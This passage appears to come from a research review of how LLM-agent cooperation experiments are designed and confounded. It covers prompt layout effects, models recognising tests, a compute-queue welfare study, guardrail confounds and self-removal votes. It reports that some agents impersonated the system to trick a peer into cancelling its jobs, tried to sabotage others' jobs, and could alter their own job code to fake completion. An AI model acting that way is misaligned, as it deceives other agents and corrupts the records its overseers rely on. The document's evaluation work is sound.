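| Persona layout | 75.2* | 77.7* | 36.0* | 7.7* |
| Framing | 19.3* | 3.3* | 9.0 | 8.8* |
| Memory | 6.2* | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds when the instructions were written as a paragraph and 23.0% when they were written as a bullet list. The researchers intended the two versions to mean the same thing, but a bullet list can give a goal more emphasis than a paragraph does. People who don't know the results should therefore judge whether the versions are equivalent.

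Few individual pairs probably cooperated at close to the average rate of 23%. The confidence interval for the gap runs from 62.0 to 88.3 points, which with 30 runs implies that cooperation rates had a standard deviation of about 35 points between runs. That is close to the maximum possible for an average of 23%, so many pairs must have cooperated nearly throughout or hardly at all. The payoffs also fell by almost exactly as much as they would if both agents always made the same choice. This drop implies that one agent defected while the other cooperated in fewer than one round in ten, so most of the recorded defection was mutual.

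Layout had a larger effect on three of the four models when they played a copy of themselves than when they played the four programs. Switching GPT-5.2 from the paragraph to the bullet list changed its cooperation by an average of 27 points against the programs, compared with 75 against a copy. For DeepSeek, the effect was smaller against a copy. If one agent becomes a little more likely to defect, its partner may respond by defecting too, which increases the difference. A shift in a group's defection rate is therefore a poor measure of how much the wording changed any single decision.

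The results against the program that always cooperates are the easiest to interpret, because defecting against it earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the paragraph, the largest difference possible, so it must have defected in essentially every round with the table and cooperated in every round with the paragraph. By the same calculation, it cooperated in about 73% of rounds with the bullet list. A researcher who used only one layout could have concluded that GPT-5.2 always or never exploits a partner that always cooperates.

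Moral framing raised cooperation compared with the other two framings, but it can explain little of GPT-5.2's 19.3-point gap. If the persona runs used the standard terms, agents already cooperated in 98.2% of rounds, so moral framing could add at most 1.8 points. In that case, most of the gap must come from the risk framing. That framing is also inaccurate for a single round, because it presents cooperation as the safer choice when a cooperator can get 0 and a defector gets at least 1.

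Every persona in the audit included the goal of maximising payoff, and the actions were always called "cooperate" and "defect". The audit therefore shows how much the layout matters, but not how often these models would cooperate with neutral labels or without a selfish goal.

### Recognising the experiment

A model trained on thousands of descriptions of the Prisoner's Dilemma may defect because it is reciting the standard answer. In the one-round game, maximising the payoff also leads to defection, so the defection of recent models is consistent with either explanation. Kundu and colleagues provide some evidence against pure recitation, because their models' choices changed with the payoffs, largely as their theory predicted.

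*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026, first posted in September 2025) audits 576 simulation studies from 350 papers to find out how often models could recognise the experiments they were in. PIMMUR stands for six requirements that a simulation should meet before researchers treat its results as emergent social behaviour. The table gives the share of studies that met each requirement.

| Principle | Requirement | All 104 strategic-interaction studies | Public goods and common-pool studies |
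|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, traits or role | 80.2% | 80.0% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents actually do | 92.3% | 96.4% |
| Memory | Agents keep information from round to round | 86.8% | 95.5% |
| Minimal-Control | Prompts don't steer agents towards the expected result | 45.7% | 57.9% |
| Unawareness | Agents can't work out what the experiment is testing | 17.3% | 10.5% |
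| Realism | Researchers compare the results with human data | 32.3% | 29.6% |

Each percentage excludes studies with missing information. For strategic interaction, the Minimal-Control and Unawareness figures match 37 and 14 of 81 studies. For public goods and common pools, they match 11 and 2 of 19.

The researchers tested for recognition by giving six recent models each study's instructions and asking them to infer the experiment and its expected outcome. Three models judged the answers, and a study failed if at least three of the six identified it. On average, the models recognised 84% of the strategic-interaction studies, compared with 65% of all studies. But a model that can name an experiment when asked may not have thought of it while playing, so a study's failure shows only that recognition could have influenced its results.

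The steering test also used six models. Each read a study's prompts and stated goal, then judged whether anything in the prompts could push agents towards the behaviour the researchers were looking for. A study failed if at least three models found steering. The results of this test are less reliable because the models disagreed widely. GPT-5.6 Terra passed 32% of the strategic-interaction studies, while Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 63%. On 33 simulations, the models' agreement with human judges averaged 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models tended to mistake ordinary personality traits for steering.

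The researchers also repeated five published experiments with changed designs. In one, agents instructed to show confirmation bias passed on fake news. Removing that instruction reduced the share of agents that believed the news from 56% to 33%. None of the five was a social dilemma, so the audit is better evidence of how often cooperation experiments are open to these problems than of how much the problems changed their results.

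### Colour names and a human benchmark

Some experimenters disguise the game so that models won't recognise it. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the prompt never named the game or mentioned prison, and models answered with a letter for blue or yellow. The prompt still instructed them to maximise their payoff over 100 rounds.

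Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, called cooperation GREEN and defection BROWN for the same reason. Their prompt also told each agent to maximise its own earnings and described its neighbours as human. They say that describing the neighbours this way substantially affected behaviour. They placed agents on the networks of an earlier experiment with people, where each player chose one action for all its neighbours. One network was a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbours each. In a second version of each network, the neighbours changed every round.

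Two cooperating neighbours earned 7 each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and every other payoff was 0. Compared with cooperating, defecting earns an agent 3 more from each neighbour that cooperates and nothing more from one that defects. If each of an agent's four neighbours independently cooperates 29% of the time, all four defect in about a quarter of rounds. An agent that also defects in those rounds gains nothing by it, although cooperating would have given each neighbour 10. These choices appear in the log as defections but fail the own-gain check.

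Of nine open models, Llama 4 came closest to the human cooperation rate on the fixed lattice, so the researchers used it for the rest of the study. Its similarity to people on that lattice is therefore partly due to how it was selected. The table gives average cooperation rates, with the standard deviation across individuals in brackets.

| Network | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, same neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
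| Uneven network, same neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Lattice, changing neighbours | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

The group rates are within ten points of each other, but in three of the four conditions the Llama agents were much more alike than the people were. The network may partly explain the exception, because agents that follow the same rule can behave differently when some have 2 neighbours and others have 16.

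The agents also responded to their neighbours differently from people. People's cooperation changed roughly linearly with the share of neighbours who had cooperated in the previous round. On the fixed lattice, the Llama agents' probability of cooperating after cooperating in the previous round typically differed from people's by about 40 percentage points. After defecting, the agents became less likely to cooperate the more their neighbours had cooperated. The goal in the prompt could explain this, because an agent gains more by defecting when more of its neighbours cooperate. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players brought some of the curves closer to the human ones but did not remove the mismatch.

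The rule that agents follow matters because groups with different rules can cooperate at the same rate and then respond in opposite ways to a change. In this invented example, x is the share of an agent's neighbours who cooperated in the last round. Three groups, each with a different rule, all settle at 40% cooperation. The experimenter then replaces a third of every agent's neighbours with programs that always cooperate.

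| Probability that an agent cooperates | Group rate before | Remaining agents' rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 + 0.75x (follows its neighbours) | 40% | 70% |
| 0.4 (ignores its neighbours) | 40% | 40% |
| 0.6 − 0.5x (takes advantage of cooperation) | 40% | 32.5% |

A researcher who had matched only the 40% to human data could not predict which of these would happen. To tell the rules apart, the researcher would have to plot each agent's choices against what its neighbours had just done.

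### Changing the wording without changing the game

Agents can prefer one neutral label over another whatever it stands for, so experimenters should also swap which label means cooperating. Suppose agents choose green in 80% of rounds when green means cooperating, and in 60% when it means defecting. They cooperate in 80% of rounds in the first version and 40% in the second. The average of 60% is a fairer estimate of how often they cooperate, and a study that used only the first version would have overstated it by 20 percentage points. Agents may also favor an option because of its position, so experimenters should swap the order of the options too.

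An experimenter can measure the effect of the goal by running one arm with a selfish goal, one with a group goal and one with no goal. If agents defect only when the prompt tells them to maximise their own payoff, the instruction explains the defection. If they also defect without a goal, the result is better evidence about the model's default behaviour. If they defect under a group goal, they are acting against their instructions. Even without a stated goal, an agent that sees points may assume that it should collect them. The arm with no goal can still give different results from the selfish arm, as it did in the catastrophe game of Huynh, Pham and colleagues.

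To test whether agents defect because they recognise the game, an experimenter can disguise it while keeping the same incentives. For example, the experimenter can multiply every payoff by 4 and add 7, which turns 5, 3, 1 and 0 into 27, 19, 11 and 7, and replace the prisoners with two firms sharing a loading dock. Adding a constant doesn't change the differences between payoffs, and multiplying changes only the units. The experimenter can then ask the model in a separate conversation whether it recognises the game. If agents defect equally often in the disguised and famous versions, and the model recognises only the famous one, the textbook answer is unlikely to explain the defection. The experimenter can also keep the famous name and story but change the payoffs so that cooperating always earns more, in which case an agent that still defects is following the name rather than the payoffs.

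### When the prompt is part of the system

An experimenter might object that every deployed agent has instructions and a context, so a test that removes them describes a system nobody will use. The objection holds when the claim is about a particular system and the test uses that system's prompt. If a company tells its purchasing agent to minimise the company's own costs, and the agent runs down a stock that other firms depend on, the loss to those firms is real whether the model or the instruction caused it. *The PIMMUR Principles* similarly does not apply its requirements to studies that test only whether a given group of machines behaves in a certain way.

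The objection fails when researchers use the same test to call a model selfish or to rank models by how cooperative they are. It also fails when the deployed prompt differs from the tested one in a way that changes the result. Ye and colleagues therefore ask researchers to decide in advance which changes are relevant to their claim. They treat moral framing as relevant, so researchers have to state which framing a claim about cooperation holds for. Persona layout is irrelevant in their view, so researchers should report any result that depends on it as sensitive to implementation.

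An operator who deploys exactly the tested prompt can rely on the result despite this sensitivity, but needs to test again after, say, turning a paragraph into a table. Textbook games are harder to defend on these grounds because a purchasing agent, for example, is rarely given a payoff table with options called "cooperate" and "defect". Even when the objection succeeds, the comparison arms are useful to the operator. If deleting one sentence from the prompt stops the agents from running down the stock, that is a simpler remedy than a penalty or a new model.

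## Tasks without a payoff table

In a public goods game, an experimenter can use the payoff formula to calculate how much a player loses by contributing. No such formula exists for an agent that works with files, job queues and messages. If the agent cancels one of its own jobs and another agent's job then runs, the experimenter has to infer what the cancelled job was worth and check whether the cancellation let the other job run. The agent may also have cancelled its job because of a software fault or a misleading message, rather than to help.

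### A queue with room for one agent

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied whether models behave as if other models' welfare mattered to them. In one of their seven settings, two agents share a queue for two processors. The responder starts with six jobs of about 18 minutes each, and the reservation leaves about a minute to spare after they finish. The recipient has six jobs of about 3 minutes each waiting behind them, and finishes none unless the responder frees a slot. Five models played both roles in every combination, for 500 runs.

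The prompts tell the agents only to act as the situation calls for. Neither agent has a score, so the experimenters infer how much the responder sacrificed by helping from how many of its six jobs it gave up, leaving out jobs lost to infrastructure failures. If they had recorded only whether the responder made a concession, they would also have counted concessions that lost it nothing. In one run, for example, the responder let go of two jobs but still finished all six.

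A purchasing version of the experiment has the same problem. The responder has $137 left after buying everything on its list, which is too little for any of the recipient's items. Cassel and colleagues therefore count only transfers of at least $1,987, the price of the recipient's whole list. Such a transfer forces the responder to drop one of its own six items. Some responders that refused said they would lose their first-aid supplies, although dropping any other item would also have been enough. One agreed to pay after the recipient corrected the responder's arithmetic. An agent can therefore refuse because it has miscalculated what it would have to give up.

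The number of jobs given up measures the responder's loss, which can differ from the recipient's gain. Six 3-minute jobs need about 18 minutes on one processor, so a responder that gives up a single job can let the recipient finish everything. One responder run by Grok 4.3 instead offered to cancel four jobs to create a nine-minute window on both processors. If it left the rest of the freed time unused, the extra jobs it lost helped nobody, but counting them makes it appear to have more regard for the recipient.

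### Commands that had no effect

Responders lowered the priority of their own jobs seven times to let the recipient go first. This had no effect, because the cluster runs jobs in the order in which agents submit them. Responders also tried ten times to raise the priority of the recipient's jobs, and the scheduler rejected every attempt. A count of helpful commands would include all 17, although none of them helped the recipient. A count of hostile commands would overstate harm in the same way, since none of the 153 attempts to cancel, delay or change the other agent's jobs succeeded.

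Agents could change the code of their own jobs, so a job that the scheduler listed as complete may not have done its work. Cassel and colleagues therefore ran two validity checks on every run. The first tests whether the responder freed a slot for each job that the recipient completed. A run fails if a recipient's job finished implausibly fast, or finished without the scheduler showing it running. The second compares the responder's completed jobs with a separate record of the queue, updated about every four seconds. This comparison catches altered jobs and errors in the experimenters' counting.

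Of the 500 runs, 46 failed a check, and some models had more failures than others. The last column below gives the lowest and highest possible averages, assuming the responder in each excluded run could have given up anywhere from none to all of its jobs.

| Responder | Share of jobs given up, valid runs | Excluded runs, out of 100 | Possible average over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 33.9% | 6 | 32.3–38.3% |
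| GPT-5.5 | 23.0% | 5 | 22.0–27.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.7% | 6 | 17.5–23.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.5% | 11 | 15.7–26.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.4% | 18 | 13.7–31.7% |

Grok's first place survives any assumption about the excluded runs, but Gemini's last place doesn't.

A responder's recorded behaviour can also result from what the other agent does. Responders gave up 9.9% of their jobs when the recipient was Grok, compared with 21% to 28% for the other recipients. But Grok asked for a slot in only 23% of runs, while the others asked in at least 86%. Gemini recipients sent ten messages that impersonated the system, one of which announced that the simulation had ended and told the responder to cancel its jobs as a "final cleanup step". The targets generally recognised the trick. If one had obeyed, the scheduler's log would have shown a sacrifice, even though the responder thought its work was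 over.

A malfunctioning agent can look indifferent. In a setting where agents could comfort a peer on a shared forum, Grok offered no support in 100 runs. It had fallen into a loop of posting idle status messages, and 88.4% of its messages were exact duplicates. Cassel and colleagues conclude that these runs don't show Grok declining to comfort a struggling agent.

### Changing the cost of helping

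Agents in the queue experiment always lost the same amount by giving up a job. In another setting, Cassel and colleagues varied how much of a sacrifice helping required. Claude Opus 4.8 monitored conversations and could step in when one agent insulted another, and the prompt said how many other conversations would go unreviewed if it stepped in. Opus always intervened when the number was 0 or 1, but only in 68% of cases at 10, 48% at 30 and 18% at 200. So its help in these conversations wasn't an automatic response to insults.

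The figures come from three of the six conversations the researchers tried. In the other three, Opus intervened at least 80% of the time at every cost, so its average over all six at a cost of 200 was at least 49%. The cost fell on other conversations and not on Opus itself, so the experiment shows how Opus weighs one agent's treatment against the rest of its work, but not whether it would give up something of its own.

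Cassel and colleagues claim only "apparent" welfare regard, because the same behaviour could come from general helpfulness, an assumption that the agents share a goal, or a habit of following human norms. The responder in the queue might also be aiming for efficiency, since giving up one job can let six others finish. An experimenter could test this by making the recipient's jobs as long as the responder's, so that each job given up makes room for only one other.

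Efficiency can't fully explain the results of the purchasing experiment. In a variant, the researchers changed the recipient's model name as shown to Opus. Opus gave to the recipient in 55.0% of sessions when the name was Claude Opus 4.8 and in 20.6% when it was GPT-5.5. The trade was the same in both cases, and the recipient's actual model made no significant difference.

### A safeguard that came with a better offer format

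A treatment can seem to work because the experimenter changed something else at the same time. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, found this problem in their own simulation of hotel bookings. Small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family played both the buyer and the seller. The treatment was a safeguard that barred the seller from asking about private matters, such as the buyer's budget, and from forcing optional extras into the basic package.

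The researchers measured success by total welfare, the sum of the buyer's and the seller's gains. Suppose a room is worth $200 to a buyer with no other option and costs the seller $120 to provide. The sale creates $80 of welfare whether the price is $190 or $150, because a lower price only moves money from the seller to the buyer. If the seller also forces the buyer to take a breakfast that is worth $5 to the buyer and costs the seller $15, welfare falls by $10.

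In the original experiment, the safeguard raised welfare at all three model sizes. But the two arms also used different offer formats. Without the safeguard, buyers had to accept or refuse a single package. With it, sellers listed optional extras separately, and a program chose the best combination for the buyer. Zhu and Chang reran the experiment with the second format in both arms.

| Model size (parameters) | Original change in welfare | Change with the same format in both arms | 95% interval for the corrected change |
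|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | +87.4 | +7.2 | −8.1 to 23.8 |
| 3 billion | +35.0 | −13.9 | −26.2 to −5.2 |
| 14 billion | +28.8 | +23.8 | −1.5 to 56.6 |

The remaining gain for the largest model was also unstable. The researchers took the four buyers whom the safeguard had helped most, by an average of 229 points, and ran each case three more times. The average gain fell to 37.6 points, with an interval from −34.2 to 109.3. Such a fall is likely when the largest of many noisy results are selected, so the original four figures are weak evidence of how much the safeguard helps those buyers.

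It was also unclear whether the sellers were trying to maximise profit. A seller with the standard "self-interested" prompt earned an average of 57.5, but one under stronger pressure to make a profit earned 33.8. The researchers therefore couldn't assume that a prompt for selfishness had produced a selfish seller, though the test covered only three buyers and doesn't establish that the added pressure lowered earnings.

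Two scripted sellers with known behaviour then replaced the model. One maximised profit, and the other forced buyers to take extras that cost more than they were worth. The table shows how the safeguard changed each outcome.

| Scripted seller | Buyers' gain | Seller's profit | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises profit | +44.0 | −68.5 | −24.5 |
| Forces wasteful extras | +44.0 | −25.3 | +18.7 |

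The profit-maximising seller already offered the package with the highest total value and kept all of that value for itself. The safeguard helped buyers in that case but reduced the total. A researcher who reported only the buyers' gain would think the safeguard worked equally well in both cases.

Zhu and Chang call their original estimate invalid and their corrected results inconclusive. Those results don't show that the safeguard fails, because the researchers hadn't confirmed the sellers' incentives or run enough repetitions.

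### Checking that agents received the treatment

The opposite problem occurs when a treatment fails to reach some of the agents. If a message reduces harmful catches by 20 percentage points but reaches only 60% of the runs in its arm, the measured reduction will be 12 points. The result is the same if the message reaches every run in its arm but also reaches 40% of the control runs by mistake.

Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, found three such failures after entering five automated agents in a competition of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games. Four of the agents tested changes in strategy, while the fifth, Milton, was supposed to receive only approved changes. For 54 minutes, agents assigned to use persuasive language sent the standard text instead. For about 32 hours, a setting meant to hold Milton's negotiation strategy fixed did not take effect, so in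 some games Milton used the randomised strategies intended for the test agents. A new selling rule then failed to start for 94 minutes. All three failures occurred because the program passed on the name of the experimental arm instead of the name of the variant.

The researchers found the failures by comparing what the agents did with what the design required. They then wrote a script that feeds recorded inputs through the live program and checks the message and strategy for each arm. In the persuasion game, for example, each seller had to recommend a set share of low-quality products. Sellers assigned 25% recommended 24.9%, and those assigned 75% recommended 74.7%.

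With language-model agents, the experimenter also has to check that the message entered the agent's context before the agent chose. In another setting studied by Cassel and colleagues, an agent manages a worker whose code receives insulting reviews. The researchers recorded whether the insults had reached the manager, because an agent doesn't necessarily read every comment posted to its project. In three runs, the worker never started because of a badly formatted command, so the manager had no worker to comfort, but these runs were still scored zero for comforting.

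Even a correctly delivered strategy can produce a different outcome when the other players change. Milton's bargaining rating in the competition rose to fourth place and then fell by nearly 400 points within a day, although its strategy stayed the same. The ratings of the four test agents moved with it. Galat and Rizoiu therefore compared strategies running at the same time instead of judging them by their ratings.

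### Sacrifices that save nobody

An agent's vote for its own removal can look like a large sacrifice even when the agent loses little by it or the vote saves nobody. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* examines such votes in a version of GovSim where agents write laws as computer code. Each agent needs 7 fish a round, and one that falls short and has no savings leaves the game for good.

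In one test, models voted on a law that would remove a named agent in the first of 12 rounds. In the scarce version, the lake holds 56 fish and can supply 28 a round, enough for four agents to take 7 each. If all five stay, the stock falls from 56 to 42 to 14, and only two can eat in the third round. If one leaves, the other four can eat in every round. The agent that leaves gives up about two rounds and can save four others. In the abundant version, the lake supplies 50 fish a round and the five agents need only 35, so an agent that leaves gives up all 12 rounds without saving anyone.

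With no further prompting, models voted for their own removal 4% of the time under abundance and 34% under scarcity. The increase suggests they took the circumstances into account. But under scarcity the voter loses less by being removed and the others gain more, so the comparison can't show which of the two mattered. Each vote was also a single question with no game before or after it, so no model lost anything by voting yes. The answers also depended heavily on wording. Under scarcity, a note praising communal duty raised the figure to 91%, and one urging self-interest lowered it to 2.5%.

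In the full games, the laws took effect, but counting the laws that passed would overstate the sacrifice. Agents passed 66 laws whose removal clause was not yet in force at the time of the vote, and only 24 of these were in runs where anyone was later removed.

The main survival measure has a similar weakness. A run counts as a success if it lasts 12 rounds and nobody starves, however many agents the laws have removed. Under scarcity, 1 of the 40 standard runs with self-governance succeeded, and in that run a law had removed four of the five agents, including the one that wrote it. The law applied only when fewer than 28 fish were left. A stock that small can sustain just one agent, so the removals probably saved the one that remained. Unless the other four had savings, they lost little by being removed, because the lake couldn't have fed all five even in the next round. If the agents had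 removed one agent while the lake was full, the other four could have survived.

Survivor counts are more informative than success rates. In the 40 scarce runs with self-governance, 18 of the 200 agents were alive at the end, the same number as in the 40 runs without it. Extended reasoning and a starting treasury of 100 units each raised the success rate to 27.5%. But 33 agents survived with extended reasoning and 56 with the treasury, because all five agents survived in ten of the 11 successful treasury runs.

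### Replaying a run without the act

To find out what an agent gave up by acting as it did and whom the act helped, an experimenter can compare what happened next with what would have happened if the agent had not acted that way. The procedure below is a proposal, not an established method.

1. Record the state just before the act, including the files, the queue, unread messages, the time left and everything in each agent's context. Keep the model versions and settings too.
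2. Confirm from the environment's own records that the act took effect.
3. Specify what the agent does instead, such as leaving its job in the queue.
4. Run the task forward from the saved state several times with the act and several times without it.
5. Compare the average outcomes for the actor and, separately, for the others.

Suppose a responder in the compute queue cancels a job. With the cancellation, the responder finishes five jobs and the recipient finishes six. Without it, the responder finishes six and the recipient finishes none. The responder therefore lost one job by cancelling, and the recipient gained six. If the recipient finished none in either case, the act would have helped nobody. If the responder finished all six in both cases, it would have given up nothing. For an act recorded as a defection, the same comparison shows how much the agent gained and how much it harmed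 others. Replays with the act are needed as well as replays without it, because the logged run is only one of the outcomes that could have followed the act.

The experimenter also has to decide how the other agents behave in the replay. Repeating their logged actions isolates the direct effect and matches a definition of own gain that holds the others' actions fixed. But those actions may no longer make sense, as when a recipient thanks the responder for a slot the responder never freed. Letting the agents choose again includes their reactions, which can be part of the harm. For example, a recipient that gets no slot might keep asking or try to trick the responder. Reporting both results is best, because a difference between them shows how much the outcome depends on the reactions.

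Agents outside the experimenter's control may change before the replay. In the competition that Galat and Rizoiu entered, the same bargaining opponents accepted 45% of near-equal offers at first and 33% after 18 hours.

Randomness in a model's outputs can hide the effect of an act. In Zhu and Chang's repeated hotel bookings, welfare had an average standard deviation of 47.8 points across identical runs, even with the model's randomness set low. The difference between one run with an act and one without it would then have a standard deviation of about 68 points. To measure an effect of 24 points with a standard error of 12, an experimenter would need about 32 runs with the act and 32 without it.

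Fixing the random seed, the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices, can make a scripted agent repeat itself exactly, but it is less useful for language models. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* notes that Anthropic's service ignores seeds. Even where a service accepts them, the act changes what the agents read next, so their later outputs can differ for reasons that have little to do with the act's effect.

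Replay takes less compute when it stops after one decision. The same study took a law from a game log and put it to new votes with small changes. Voters approved it 8% of the time when it removed a named agent at once, and 55% when the removal depended on a later crisis and the ballot named nobody. This shows how the timing and wording of the ballot affected the vote. To find out whether the law would have saved anyone, the experimenter would have to continue the game after each vote.
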